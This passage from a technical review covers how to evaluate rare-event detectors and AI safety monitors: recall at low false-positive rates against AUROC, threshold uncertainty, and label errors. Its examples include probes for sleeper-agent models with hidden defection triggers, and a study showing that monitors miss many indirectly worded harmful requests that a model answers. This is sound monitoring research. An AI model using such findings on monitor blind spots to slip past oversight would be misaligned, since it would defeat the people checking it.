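| Divided by α (mean recall) | 80% | 21% | 2.5% |
| Rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Recall at 1% | 80% | 30% | 5% |

All three versions rank the detectors correctly for a 1% budget, but a reader who mistakes one version for another will be badly misled. B's 0.60 looks like a weak AUROC, even though B catches 30% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

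Partial AUROC weights all false-positive rates in its range equally. Nine tenths of the range from 0 to 1% lies above 0.1%, so if an operator can tolerate a rate of at most 0.1%, partial AUROC over that range mostly reflects performance at thresholds the operator can't use. Its advantage over recall at a single false-positive rate is that it changes little when one or two cases cross a threshold.

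Gao tuned a monitor for partial AUROC up to 10%, on a task of predicting from a request whether a model would refuse it. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Someone choosing by AUROC would have kept the monitor that was worse at that budget. The result is weak evidence for the tuning method, though, because Gao had already seen the test results, and the same approach with a 5% budget cut recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

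Logarithmic axes cure the weighting problem for anyone who looks at the curve and doesn't need a single number. Redwood uses a variant, the logit scale, where

logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

A logit axis stretches both ends of the scale, so that 99% and 99.9% recall are as far apart as 1% and 0.1%. A plain logarithmic axis would squeeze the first pair together. Redwood finds that ROC curves at low false-positive rates tend to be straight lines on logit axes. When recall is also low, a straight line means that recall is approximately proportional to a power of the false-positive rate, which is the relation Li and Yu derive for power-law tails. It is easy to extend a straight line to unmeasured budgets, but Gao does not do this, and reports no recall where the data can't support a threshold.

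### An argument from privacy

The main source for this practice in machine learning is a privacy paper, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). Membership inference attacks, which Tobaben and colleagues also study, try to detect which records were in a model's training data. Those records, called members, are the positive cases. Carlini and colleagues objected that researchers were judging these attacks by accuracy and AUROC. They proposed using recall at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and noted that many areas of computer security already did this.

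Their argument uses two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both are right 50.05% of the time overall, even though A exposes some users with certainty and an attacker learns almost nothing about anyone from B.

A budget of 0.1% would barely separate A from B. At that rate, A catches the 0.1% of members it identifies with certainty and about another 0.1% by chance, so its recall is about 0.2%, compared with roughly 0.1% for B. At a budget of 0.001%, A still catches 0.1% of members, around a hundred times as many as B. To reveal a small group that a detector identifies with certainty, the budget has to be well below the group's share of all members.

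Real attacks had the same fault as B, but more severely. The simplest one classifies a record as training data if the model's error on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 held back, and it was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, where the attack should have been most reliable at identifying training data, only 48% had been in the training data. Among the 1% with the highest error, none had. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's recall was zero. Its scores had the same lopsided shape as detector C's, so they were good for ruling out membership but not for finding members.

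Their own attack uses likelihood ratios. For each record, it estimates how the error is distributed among models trained with the record and among models trained without it, then checks which distribution better fits the observed error. Its accuracy on the image classifier was 63.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best earlier attack, but at low false-positive rates it found about ten times as many members. The researchers preferred recall and the false-positive rate to precision because the share of members in a population is often unknown.

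### The appeal to alignment researchers

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, April 2024) reports Anthropic's tests of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The tested models had a hidden trigger that made them "defect", or act on a harmful hidden goal, and the probes predicted when this would happen with an AUROC above 99%.

Rozenshteyn, who came from privacy research, replied with a forum post headed *PSA*, asking anyone presenting a classifier for misalignment to report recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve with both axes logarithmic. Probes are hard to compare by AUROC when the values all fall between 97% and 99%. Anthropic's plots zoomed in on false-positive rates below 5%, so a reader could estimate recall at 1% but not at 0.1%. A researcher with a better probe would have had no figure to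 beat. One reply included the headline plot redrawn on logarithmic axes and a table of the three recalls.

The post borrows its reasoning from Carlini and colleagues, but only part of it applies to monitors. An attack that exposes one person in a thousand has still violated that person's privacy. A monitor that reliably identifies one harmful conversation in a thousand and scores the rest at random would find one of the 1,000 in the hypothetical million, and few operators would call that a success. Monitors need low false-positive rates because of the cost of review, which justifies a strict alarm budget but doesn't make low recall acceptable.

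Recent papers on monitors partly follow the appeal. *Telling FIBS* reports recall at a 1% budget alongside AUROC. On the steps scored by both probes and monitors, one probe beat every monitor on both measures, so the measures don't always conflict. Karne also uses a 1% budget and tests a range from 0.1% to 10%. Gao uses budgets of 5% and 10%, far looser than Redwood's 0.01%. These papers are too few to show what most researchers do, but Karne writes that evaluators still judge monitors by recall, AUROC or F1 (which combines precision and recall) on a set of harmful prompts.

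Two monitors with similar AUROCs can have very different recall at a fixed alarm budget. Gao tested monitors on whether a user's message concerned a high-stakes situation. One that used only the words had an AUROC of 0.940, and one that also used activations had 0.957. At the 5% budget, the first caught 38% of high-stakes messages and the second 64%. However, Gao had only 69 low-stakes cases for setting the thresholds and wanted 95% confidence of staying within budget, which made the thresholds very strict. The realised false-positive rates were 0.3% and 0.7%, so these figures are recall at a false-positive rate below 1%, not at 5%.

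In the same paper, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. Some of this contrast may come from a change of unit. The AUROC compares single attempts at a task, but recall and false alarms are counted over cases of ten attempts each, where one high-scoring harmless attempt is enough to cause a false alarm.

### 647 harmful requests

Karne's experiment tests whether monitors catch the requests that a model would answer. It uses 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. The target model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, replied eight times to each version, and a version counts as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

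Seven monitors then scored every version. Four were text guards, models that classify a prompt from its text alone. Two were probes on the target model's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor kept one threshold throughout, the one that flagged 1% of the 10,000 WildChat prompts. On the indirect versions, the results were:

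| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, all 647 | Recall, 307 refused | Recall, 340 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% | 66% | 24% |

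For the text guards, AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 and recall on answered requests from 4% to 55%. The choice of measure explains only part of this gap, because the two figures also describe different requests. The attention probe shows the two effects separately. Over all 647 requests, its AUROC is 0.92 and its recall at 1% is 45%, a difference due to the measure. Restricting the positive cases to requests that the model answered then halves recall to 22%, with the measure and threshold unchanged.

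The ranking of the monitors depends on which positive cases are used. The attention probe ranks first on refused requests but fifth on answered ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard ties for fourth on refused requests and ranks first on answered ones. The ranking also depends on the measure, since gpt-oss-safeguard has a lower AUROC than either probe but catches more of the 647 at the 1% budget.

At its one fixed threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions of the requests, 77% of the direct versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Its measured recall could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 94%, depending on how the test set was worded. The benchmarks as published would have shown little of this variation, because only 14 of their 647 requests were indirect, while 335 were blunt and 298 were direct.

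Karne graded the answers against the original requests to check whether the indirect versions asked for something milder, which could have justified answering them. The model refused 344 requests in the blunt version but answered them in an indirect one. For 297 of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

A harder problem is that the answered and refused requests may differ in severity. If the model tends to answer less serious requests, the monitors may miss them because they are less serious. Karne compared recall within eight categories of harm and found that recall, pooled over the text guards, was higher on refused requests in every category. This counts against the explanation, though severity could still differ within a category. The size of the gap also depends on the model being protected. With a second target, Qwen3-32B, Llama Guard 3's recall on refused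 indirect requests was 3.4 times its recall on answered ones, but the ratio for gpt-oss-safeguard was 1.0.

The right set of requests for measuring recall depends on what the monitor is for. If an operator uses it to stop harmful answers, recall on answered requests is the relevant figure. Flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway adds nothing, but recall on a general benchmark counts it as a success. An operator who uses flags to find and ban malicious users wants to know about refused requests as well.

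### The model's own refusals as the standard

If a model already refuses some harmful requests, a natural test of a monitor is whether it does better than those refusals. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treat refusal as a detector with a single operating point, counting refused harmless prompts as false alarms and refused harmful prompts as hits. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compare the hits.

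Across 15 models and a test set of 2,248 reworded prompts, the median model refused 4.5% of harmless prompts and 32% of harmful ones. With its threshold set to flag harmless prompts at the same rate as refusal, the original Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful prompts using activations at the end of the user's request. At that same rate, a classifier based on weighted word counts caught 24%, and Llama Guard 3 caught just under 40%. Latent Guard caught 44% when the same calculation used activations at the last position before the model's reply.

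That looks like a win for the monitor, but a short formula shows where the extra hits come from. Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and let h_ref and h_ans be the monitor's recall on refused and answered harmful prompts. Then

gain over refusal = (1 − r) × h_ans − r × (1 − h_ref).

Only the first term can be positive, so every gain comes from prompts labelled "answered". At the median values for the 44% monitor (r = 0.32, h_ref = 0.94, h_ans = 0.18), the monitor gains 0.12 on answered prompts and loses 0.02 on refused ones. The labels came from a search for stock refusal phrases. Mishra and colleagues had 135 replies to harmful prompts audited, all labelled as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used different phrases. The labels on the positive cases, rather than their wording, therefore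 account for much of the monitor's advantage, which is over the phrase search and not over the model.

A comparison at matched false-alarm rates also depends on the mix of harmless prompts. This set contained 300 harmless requests written like jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into complying) and 236 that only sounded alarming. When the threshold was set to match refusal's false-alarm rate on the alarming-sounding prompts alone, some probes beat refusal by about 50 percentage points. But the model refused only 4% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while a linear probe that read activations at the end of the request flagged 59% of them at that threshold.

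### Is a single operating point arbitrary?

Critics of recall at a fixed false-positive rate can fairly ask why 1% and not 2%. For an operator with 2,000 reviews a week there is a good answer. For a researcher comparing monitors with no deployment in mind, 1% is just a round number, and it can pick the winner. Karne's sweep over budgets gives the number of requests, out of the 344 that the model answered only in softer wording, that each monitor let through:

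| Monitor | Budget 0.1% | Budget 1% | Budget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 162 | 108 (at 7.2%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 85 |
| Attention probe | 337 | 259 | 93 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 107 |
| Latent Guard | 320 | 261 | 170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 272 |

The ranking of the detectors changed with the alarm budget. At 1%, gpt-oss-safeguard missed the fewest positives, but WildGuard missed the fewest at 0.1% and 10%. Qwen3Guard missed all 344 at 0.1% and came second at 10%. Replacing the benign pool also changed the ranking. When thresholds were set to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts, WildGuard missed 258 positives and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 270, the reverse of their earlier order at 1%.

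Reporting recall at one point on the ROC curve discards information that would sometimes change the decision. But AUROC isn't a neutral alternative. It weights all false-positive rates equally, so 99% of the weight falls on rates above 1%. Carlini and colleagues point out that more than half of the area comes from rates above 50%, at which no attack would be useful. An evaluator who reports AUROC is therefore also choosing which thresholds count, and giving most of the weight to ones that almost no operator of a rare-event detector could use.

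Carlini and colleagues ask for the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes every time, with recall at one low false-positive rate as an optional summary for quickly comparing versions of an attack. A paper on monitors can also plot the full curve and mark its alarm budget on it. Researchers who want to publish one number should fix the budget and the benign pool before they see any results, because either choice could have changed which of Karne's seven monitors came out best.

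## How much data a threshold in the tail needs

With a benign pool of 10,000 prompts and a false-positive budget of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest-scoring prompts. Another sample of the same traffic would contain a different ten, and the threshold would move. Recall has a separate error because it is estimated from a sample of harmful cases, which is usually much smaller. Enlarging one sample doesn't reduce the error from the other.

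### The false-positive rate a threshold really has

Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at the k-th highest score in a pool of n harmless scores. The false-positive rate this threshold produces on future traffic varies from pool to pool, but how much it varies doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution.

To see why, replace each harmless score with the share of all harmless traffic that scores higher. A median score becomes 0.5, and a score that one case in a thousand beats becomes 0.001. If there are no ties, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, whether the original scores were normal, skewed or heavy-tailed. The k-th highest score has the k-th smallest share, and that share is the false-positive rate of a threshold placed there. The k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers follows a beta distribution, so

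false-positive rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

If the threshold is the kth-highest score in a pool of n, the fraction of the population scoring above it has a mean of k/(n + 1) and, when k is a small part of n, a standard deviation of about √k/n. The relative error is therefore about 1/√k. A pool of ten million gives no better relative precision than a pool of 10,000 if the threshold is the tenth-highest score in both.

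For n = 10,000 and k = 10, the true rate lies between 0.048% and 0.171% for 95% of pools. (Karne's rule leaves ten scores above the threshold and so uses the 11th, which gives 0.055% to 0.184%.) Applied to the million conversations with a budget of 0.1%, the formula gives these 95% ranges:

| Benign pool | k | True false-positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% | 25 to 3,700 |
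| 10,000 | 10 | 0.048% to 0.17% | 480 to 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.081% to 0.12% | 810 to 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% | 940 to 1,060 |

The four reviewers can read 2,000 flags a week and were expecting about 1,000 false alarms. With an unlucky pool of 10,000, they would get 1,700 every week, because the error in a frozen threshold persists.

Research pools are often even smaller. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of membership inference on a language model, has 4,832 held-out cases, so its threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate is the fifth-highest score. By the beta formula, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.21%. For groups with fewer than 100 held-out cases, the study uses the highest score as its 1% threshold. With 50 cases, the true rate at that threshold averages 2% and exceeds 5.8% one time in twenty.

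An operator who must not exceed the budget can pick a smaller k. To be 95% sure of staying within 0.1% with a pool of 10,000, the operator has to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which uses only half the budget on average. If the pool has fewer than about 3/α cases, even its highest score doesn't give 95% confidence. The minimum pool is 59 harmless cases for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for the 0.01% that Redwood gives as realistic. Gao's 69 low-stakes cases are just above the minimum for 5%, and by this calculation only the highest of the 69 scores could serve as the threshold.

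Heavy tails make the threshold's value vary more. For the tenth-highest of 10,000 scores, the 95% range is 2.9 to 3.3 standard deviations if the scores are normal. If they follow a power law that starts at 1, the range is 8.4 to 12.8 with an exponent of 3, and 585 to 2,085 with an exponent of 1. The false-positive rate has the same range in all three cases, so large changes in a recalculated threshold are not proof that the false-positive rate also changes a lot.

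How much this error changes recall depends on the slope of the ROC curve. As the false positive rate goes from 0.048% to 0.171%, recall stays at 80% for detector A, which scores most harmful cases above every harmless one. Recall rises from 7% to 13% for the normal detector B and from 0.24% to 0.85% for the power-law detector C.

### Extrapolating beyond the pool

A budget of 0.001% amounts to a tenth of a case in a pool of 10,000, so no amount of counting can set the threshold. Extreme value theory offers a way to extend the tail from the scores that the pool does contain:

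1. Choose a high level u, such as the 95th percentile of the harmless scores. Let N_u of the n scores exceed it.
2. Subtract u from each of these scores to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. For a harmless score X above u, it gives P(X − u > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ the shape.
4. Multiply by N_u/n, the share of scores above u, set the result equal to the budget α and solve for the threshold:

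threshold = u + (β/ξ) × [(nα/N_u)^(−ξ) − 1].

A positive ξ means a power-law tail with exponent 1/ξ. As ξ approaches 0 the tail becomes exponential, and a negative ξ means that the scores have an upper limit. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) justifies this form with the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, under which the excesses of most common distributions approach it as u rises. The theorem doesn't specify how high u has to be. Fitting can also fail, and the same paper reports that the parameters could not be computed for some of the anomaly detectors it compared.

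For example, with n = 10,000, N_u = 500, u = 3, β = 1 and ξ = 0.25, a false-positive budget of 0.001% gives nα/N_u = 0.0002 and a threshold of 32.6. With 500 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.06, so the true shape could easily be 0.15 or 0.35. If it is 0.35, the threshold of 32.6 has a false-positive rate of 0.0048%, nearly five times the budget. If it is 0.15, the rate is about a sixteenth of the budget, and the operator loses recall because the threshold is higher than it needs to be.

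Fitting the tail is safer when the threshold falls within the range of the pool, but it gains little there. For a budget of 0.1%, the same fit gives a threshold of 9.6, where the two alternative shapes imply true rates of 0.05% and 0.16%. Using the tenth-highest score as the threshold gave almost the same range of rates without any fitting.

Published uses mostly stay in this safe region. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares* (2026) searches for flares in 9,104 quasars. It fits the distribution above the 95th percentile and sets the false-alarm probability at 1%, which gives 92 candidates. Taking the top 1% of scores would have given 91, about as many as a 1% false-alarm rate would be expected to flag if none of the quasars had flared. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method could in principle reach false-alarm rates below one divided by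 the pool size, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%.

The standard version for data that arrive continuously is SPOT (streaming peaks over threshold), which *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) credits to Siffer and colleagues (2017). SPOT fits the tail to an initial batch and then updates the fit as new scores arrive. *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024), which uses SPOT to detect when a household is charging a car, describes the rule for each new score. A score below u counts as normal. A score between u and the threshold is added to the fit, which changes the threshold. A score above the threshold raises an alarm and is left out of the fit, so that real anomalies don't raise the threshold.

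That last part of the rule becomes a weakness when the harmless scores change. If a product launch pushes a large group of harmless conversations above the threshold, SPOT treats each one as an anomaly and keeps it out of the fit, so the threshold may adjust slowly. A variant called DSPOT first subtracts a moving average of recent normal scores. This corrects for drift in the average but not for a change in the tail's shape. SPOT can also miss a score that is unusual for its time but not extreme overall. *A Survey of Time Series Anomaly Detection Methods in the AIOps Domain* (2023) attributes this to SPOT's focus on extreme values.

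People still use SPOT, sometimes with adjustments that mean its false-alarm rate is no longer known. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, multiplies the SPOT threshold by an extra factor, so the alarm rate no longer matches the tail probability chosen for SPOT.

Whatever formula is used, a threshold fitted to one pool can have a different false-positive rate on another. If the share of harmless scores above u doubles and the distribution of excesses over u stays the same, the false-positive rate doubles at every threshold above u. With k = 100, sampling error can move a nominal 1% rate to between about 0.8% and 1.2%, but Karne's 1% thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second chat collection.

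### Recall from a few harmful cases

Suppose a monitor catches 16 of 20 harmful conversations. The estimated recall r is 80%, and the Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples, is

[r + z²/(2m) ± z √(r(1 − r)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m),

where m is the number of harmful cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 58% to 92%. The simpler textbook interval, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/m), gives 62% to 98%, and if the monitor had caught all 20 it would have had no width at all.

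When recall is near 80%, estimating it to within ±10 percentage points takes about 60 harmful cases, and estimating it to within ±5 points takes about 250. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need 250,000 conversations to contain 250 harmful ones.

Some published comparisons use very few examples. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) tests two attacks on genomic models with 13 members and 103 non-members. In one setting, at a false-positive rate of 1%, its own attack identifies four members (30.77% recall, with a 95% interval of 13% to 58%) and the baseline identifies none (0% to 23%). Because both attacks were tested on the same 13 members, it is better to compare them only on the members where they disagree. There are four, and all favour the new attack. If the two attacks were equally good, all four would favour the same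 attack one time in eight. The threshold is also uncertain, because a 1% rate allows only one false alarm among 103 non-members. The true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

The same approach suits monitors. Karne's two best monitors on answered requests caught 55% and 47% of the 340 requests, with intervals of roughly 50% to 60% and 42% to 52%. One monitor could still be better than the other even though the intervals overlap. Checking this would require counting the requests that each caught and the other missed.

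When an evaluator sees no false positives in m fresh harmless cases, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3/m on the true false-positive rate. This is the rate f at which the chance of seeing none, (1 − f)^m, is 5%. A monitor with no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts may therefore have a false-positive rate of up to 1%, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms on the million conversations. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports recall at a false-positive rate of 0%. The threshold must be one that no non-member in the sample passed, so the upper limit on its true false-positive rate depends on how many non-members the sample contained.

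### Sampling more where harm is likely

Random sampling wastes most of the labelling effort on ordinary conversations. An evaluator can sample some kinds of cases more heavily, as long as every case has a known probability of selection and is weighted by the inverse of that probability.

The monitor with a threshold of 70 misses 200 harmful conversations, and reviewers have time to read 9,000 of the 989,210 unflagged ones. If they choose at random, they will find about two of the misses. If they choose only among the 90,060 conversations that scored between 50 and 70, they will read one in ten and should find about 15 of the 150 misses there. Counting each of those ten times gives an estimate of 150, with a standard error of about 37. The other 50 misses scored below 50, so this sample can't include them. Reviewers also have to read some conversations from that range, even though 9,000 chosen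 from it at random would contain only half a miss on average.

(An enriched test set also distorts precision unless the evaluator corrects for it.)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate rare cases instead of waiting for them. Their method, RareTrap, estimates how often a language model gives an extremely long or repetitive response. It relies on subset simulation, an engineering technique that splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

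P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

One of their runs tested the model Qwen3-14B for responses with a repetition score of at least 0.99 out of 1. It went as follows:

1. RareTrap drew 1,000 prompts at random from a fixed distribution and scored the responses. The top tenth scored above 0.382.
2. It kept those 100 prompts and made random changes to them, using a rule that preserves the original distribution and rejects any change that takes the score below 0.382. This produced 900 more prompts, for a sample of 1,000 from the region above 0.382.
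3. It repeated the step. The top tenth of the second sample scored above 0.566, and the top tenth of the third above 0.646.
4. In the fourth sample, 41% of the responses reached 0.99.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.00041. It took 3,700 responses, and direct sampling with the same number would have found one or two past the threshold. The relative standard error would be about 17% if all the prompts were independent, but it is larger in practice because the altered prompts resemble the ones they came from.

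Eshra and colleagues checked the method against direct sampling in four configurations, with five runs each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim that the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities, and they warn that ties in the severity score can bias the result.

The probabilities were also estimated on artificial prompts. RareTrap builds each prompt by choosing 40 tokens (words or fragments of words) near random points in the internal vocabulary space of a second model. Changing that second model lowered the estimated chance that Nvidia's Nemotron Nano would produce a response of 20,000 tokens or more from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in deployment.

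Subset simulation could in principle measure a monitor's false-positive rate far into the tail, using the monitor's own score as the severity and a generator that produces only harmless prompts. Measuring recall requires a severity score from a source other than the monitor, because the harmful cases the monitor misses have low monitor scores, and a search for high scores would move away from them.

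### Wrong labels

All these calculations assume that the labels are right. Suppose an automated grader labels the million conversations, finds all 1,000 harmful ones and mislabels 0.2% of the rest. The harmful class then includes 1,998 harmless conversations, which make up about two thirds of it.

If the mislabelled conversations score like other harmless ones, the monitor with a threshold of 70 flags about 20 of them. Its measured recall is then (800 + 20)/2,998, or 27%, although its true recall is 80%. But if the same features cause both the grader and the monitor to make mistakes, the labelling errors can make the monitor look better than it is. If the monitor also flags 80% of the mislabelled conversations, measured recall stays at 80%, and about 1,600 false alarms are counted as hits. This is a particular risk when the grader and the monitor are both language models. Errors on this scale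 occurred in the replies that Mishra and colleagues had audited.

Mistakes in the other direction put harmful cases in the benign pool, which makes the threshold too strict, mainly for good detectors. At a base rate of 0.1%, a pool of 10,000 unscreened conversations contains about ten harmful ones, the same number that a false-positive budget of 0.1% allows above the threshold. Detector A would rank eight of them at the top, so only two harmless cases would score above the threshold, and its true false-positive rate would be about 0.02%. A poor detector would scatter the ten through the pool, so its threshold would hardly change.

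A reviewer who reads 100 conversations a day can check the pool's 50 highest-scoring ones in half a day and remove any that are harmful before anyone sets the threshold. In a test set, rereading only the apparent false alarms biases recall upwards, because it can turn some of them into hits but can't find misses among the apparent correct negatives.

### Cases that come in clusters

The beta and binomial formulas also assume independent cases. If the ten highest scores in a pool all come from one user who writes violent fiction, they say little more about the tail than one score would. A common correction divides the sample size by

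1 + (c − 1)ρ,

where c is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. With 500 users, 20 conversations each and a ρ of 0.2 for whether the monitor flags a conversation, the 10,000 conversations are worth about 2,100. A threshold at the tenth-highest score is then about as uncertain as one at the second-highest of 2,100, with a true rate between roughly 0.01% and 0.27%.

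A quick check is to count the distinct users among the cases above the threshold. To get a 95% interval, the evaluator can resample whole clusters with replacement, redo the calculation each time and take the middle 95% of the results. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* resamples pairs, keeping each member with its matched non-member. For Karne's 647 requests, each in three wordings, the evaluator would resample requests, since the three versions of a request share an intent.

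Dependence can also come from how the detector is built. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues (LiRA) uses many comparison models, called shadow models. Evaluators usually draw every training set from the same fixed collection, often using half of it each time. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that overlapping training sets make the models too alike. This multiplies the variance of the scores by about 1 − N/N₊, where N is the size of each training set and N₊ is the size of the collection. When N is half of N₊, the apparent separation between members and non-members grows by a factor of √2, enough to raise a true AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77. Dividing the variances by 1 − N/N₊ removed most of the inflation on a set of medical images. On census data, it tended to overcorrect when N was a large share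 of N₊, because part of the variance comes from the training algorithm and doesn't shrink.

### The same attack, run twelve times

Researchers have studied reproducibility at very low false-positive rates most closely in membership inference. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) repeated LiRA twelve times on the same 50,000 images, changing only the random seeds. Each run trained 256 models with standard precautions against overfitting. An image counted as flagged in a run if LiRA identified it as training data for at least one of the models trained on it.

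| | Target 0.001% | Target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in at least one run | 4,833 | 18,132 |
| Flagged in all twelve runs | 367 | 2,748 |
| Share flagged in all twelve | 7.6% | 15.2% |
| The same share for two runs, on average | 49.8% | 52.1% |
| Typical deviation of a threshold from the median | 39.5% | 12.0% |

Two runs agree on only about half of the pictures that either one flags, so a single run is a poor way to decide which people's records need protection. The share for all twelve runs makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because adding a run can only lower that share.

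Sample size explains part of the problem. Each model has about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of 25,000 is 0.25 images. The threshold therefore has to be above every non-member's score, and by the rule of three the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.012%, twelve times the target. When Jebreel and colleagues set thresholds on the model under attack, they measured a false-positive rate of exactly zero. A real attacker can't set thresholds this way, so they also took the median threshold from the other 255 models. The achieved rate then averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points across models, which means that a few models had rates far above the average. For models trained without the extra precautions, the rate averaged 0.002%.

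Recall also varied between models. With thresholds set on the attacked model, it was 2.7% at a target of 0.1% and 0.25% at a target of 0.001%, with standard deviations across models of 0.7 and 0.20 points. A recall of 0.25% is about 62 members, and chance variation in a count of 62 would give a standard deviation of only 0.03 points. Most of the variation must therefore come from differences between the models and their thresholds, so using more members would not have reduced it much.

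Ranking the pictures by vulnerability gave steadier results, with an average correlation of 0.83 between the rankings from two runs. About 90% of the pictures that dropped out of the top 1% remained in the top 6%. Some of this stability comes from ranking pictures by their median score over many models, whereas a single model was enough to flag a picture. The rankings were less stable at the very top, where two runs shared 330 of their 500 highest-ranked pictures and all twelve runs shared 134.

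Jälkö and colleagues prove that when records are pooled under one threshold, the pooled false-positive rate is the average of the rates for individual records, which may vary widely. In their experiments, pooling overstated the average recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rescaling each record's scores by the mean and standard deviation of its scores when it is not in the training data brought the estimate close to the true average. This worked even with 64 models, compared with the 4,096 used for the reference figure.

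A threshold can also produce fewer false positives than intended. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* derives its threshold from a formula, and in the paper's own tests of this one method, the false-positive rate stayed below the target on all three datasets.

Few researchers repeat their runs. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of membership inference on language models, uses a single random seed. Most of the methods it covers are deterministic, but five depend on the seed. None of the original papers for those five reports results for more than one seed, because repeated runs take too much compute.

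## Precision, hit rate and the precision–recall curve

A detector's recall and false-positive rate determine its precision at any base rate, including base rates that differ from the test set's.

### Precision at any base rate

In the formula for the alarm budget, the expected number of flags is the sum of hits and false alarms. Dividing the hits by that sum gives

precision = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate].

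The same relation is simpler in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [recall / false-positive rate].

For the monitor with a threshold of 70, recall is 80 times the false-positive rate. The odds of harm are 1 to 999 before a flag and 80 to 999 after it, so precision is 7.4%. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate would lift it to 13.8%.

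If an evaluator has enriched a test set so that a share q of it is harmful, the precision measured on it needs this correction:

odds in deployment = odds in the test × [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)],

where "odds" means precision / (1 − precision). The correction needs neither recall nor the false-positive rate, so a reader can apply it to a published precision as long as the paper gives q. It assumes that the detector would have the same recall and false-positive rate in deployment as in the test.

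### A text-safety service

In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, gambling harm and bullying on platforms with young users. The English part of the test had 1,410 synthetic cases, about half of them harmful. A case counted as flagged if the service recommended some action, such as review by a moderator. Recall was 88.6% and the false-positive rate was 1.3% (95% interval 0.7% to 2.4%).

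The formula gives these precisions. The last column varies only the false-positive rate, over its interval:

| Base rate | Precision | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.6% | 97% to 99% |
| 10% | 88% | 80% to 93% |
| 1% | 41% | 27% to 56% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% to 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.3% |

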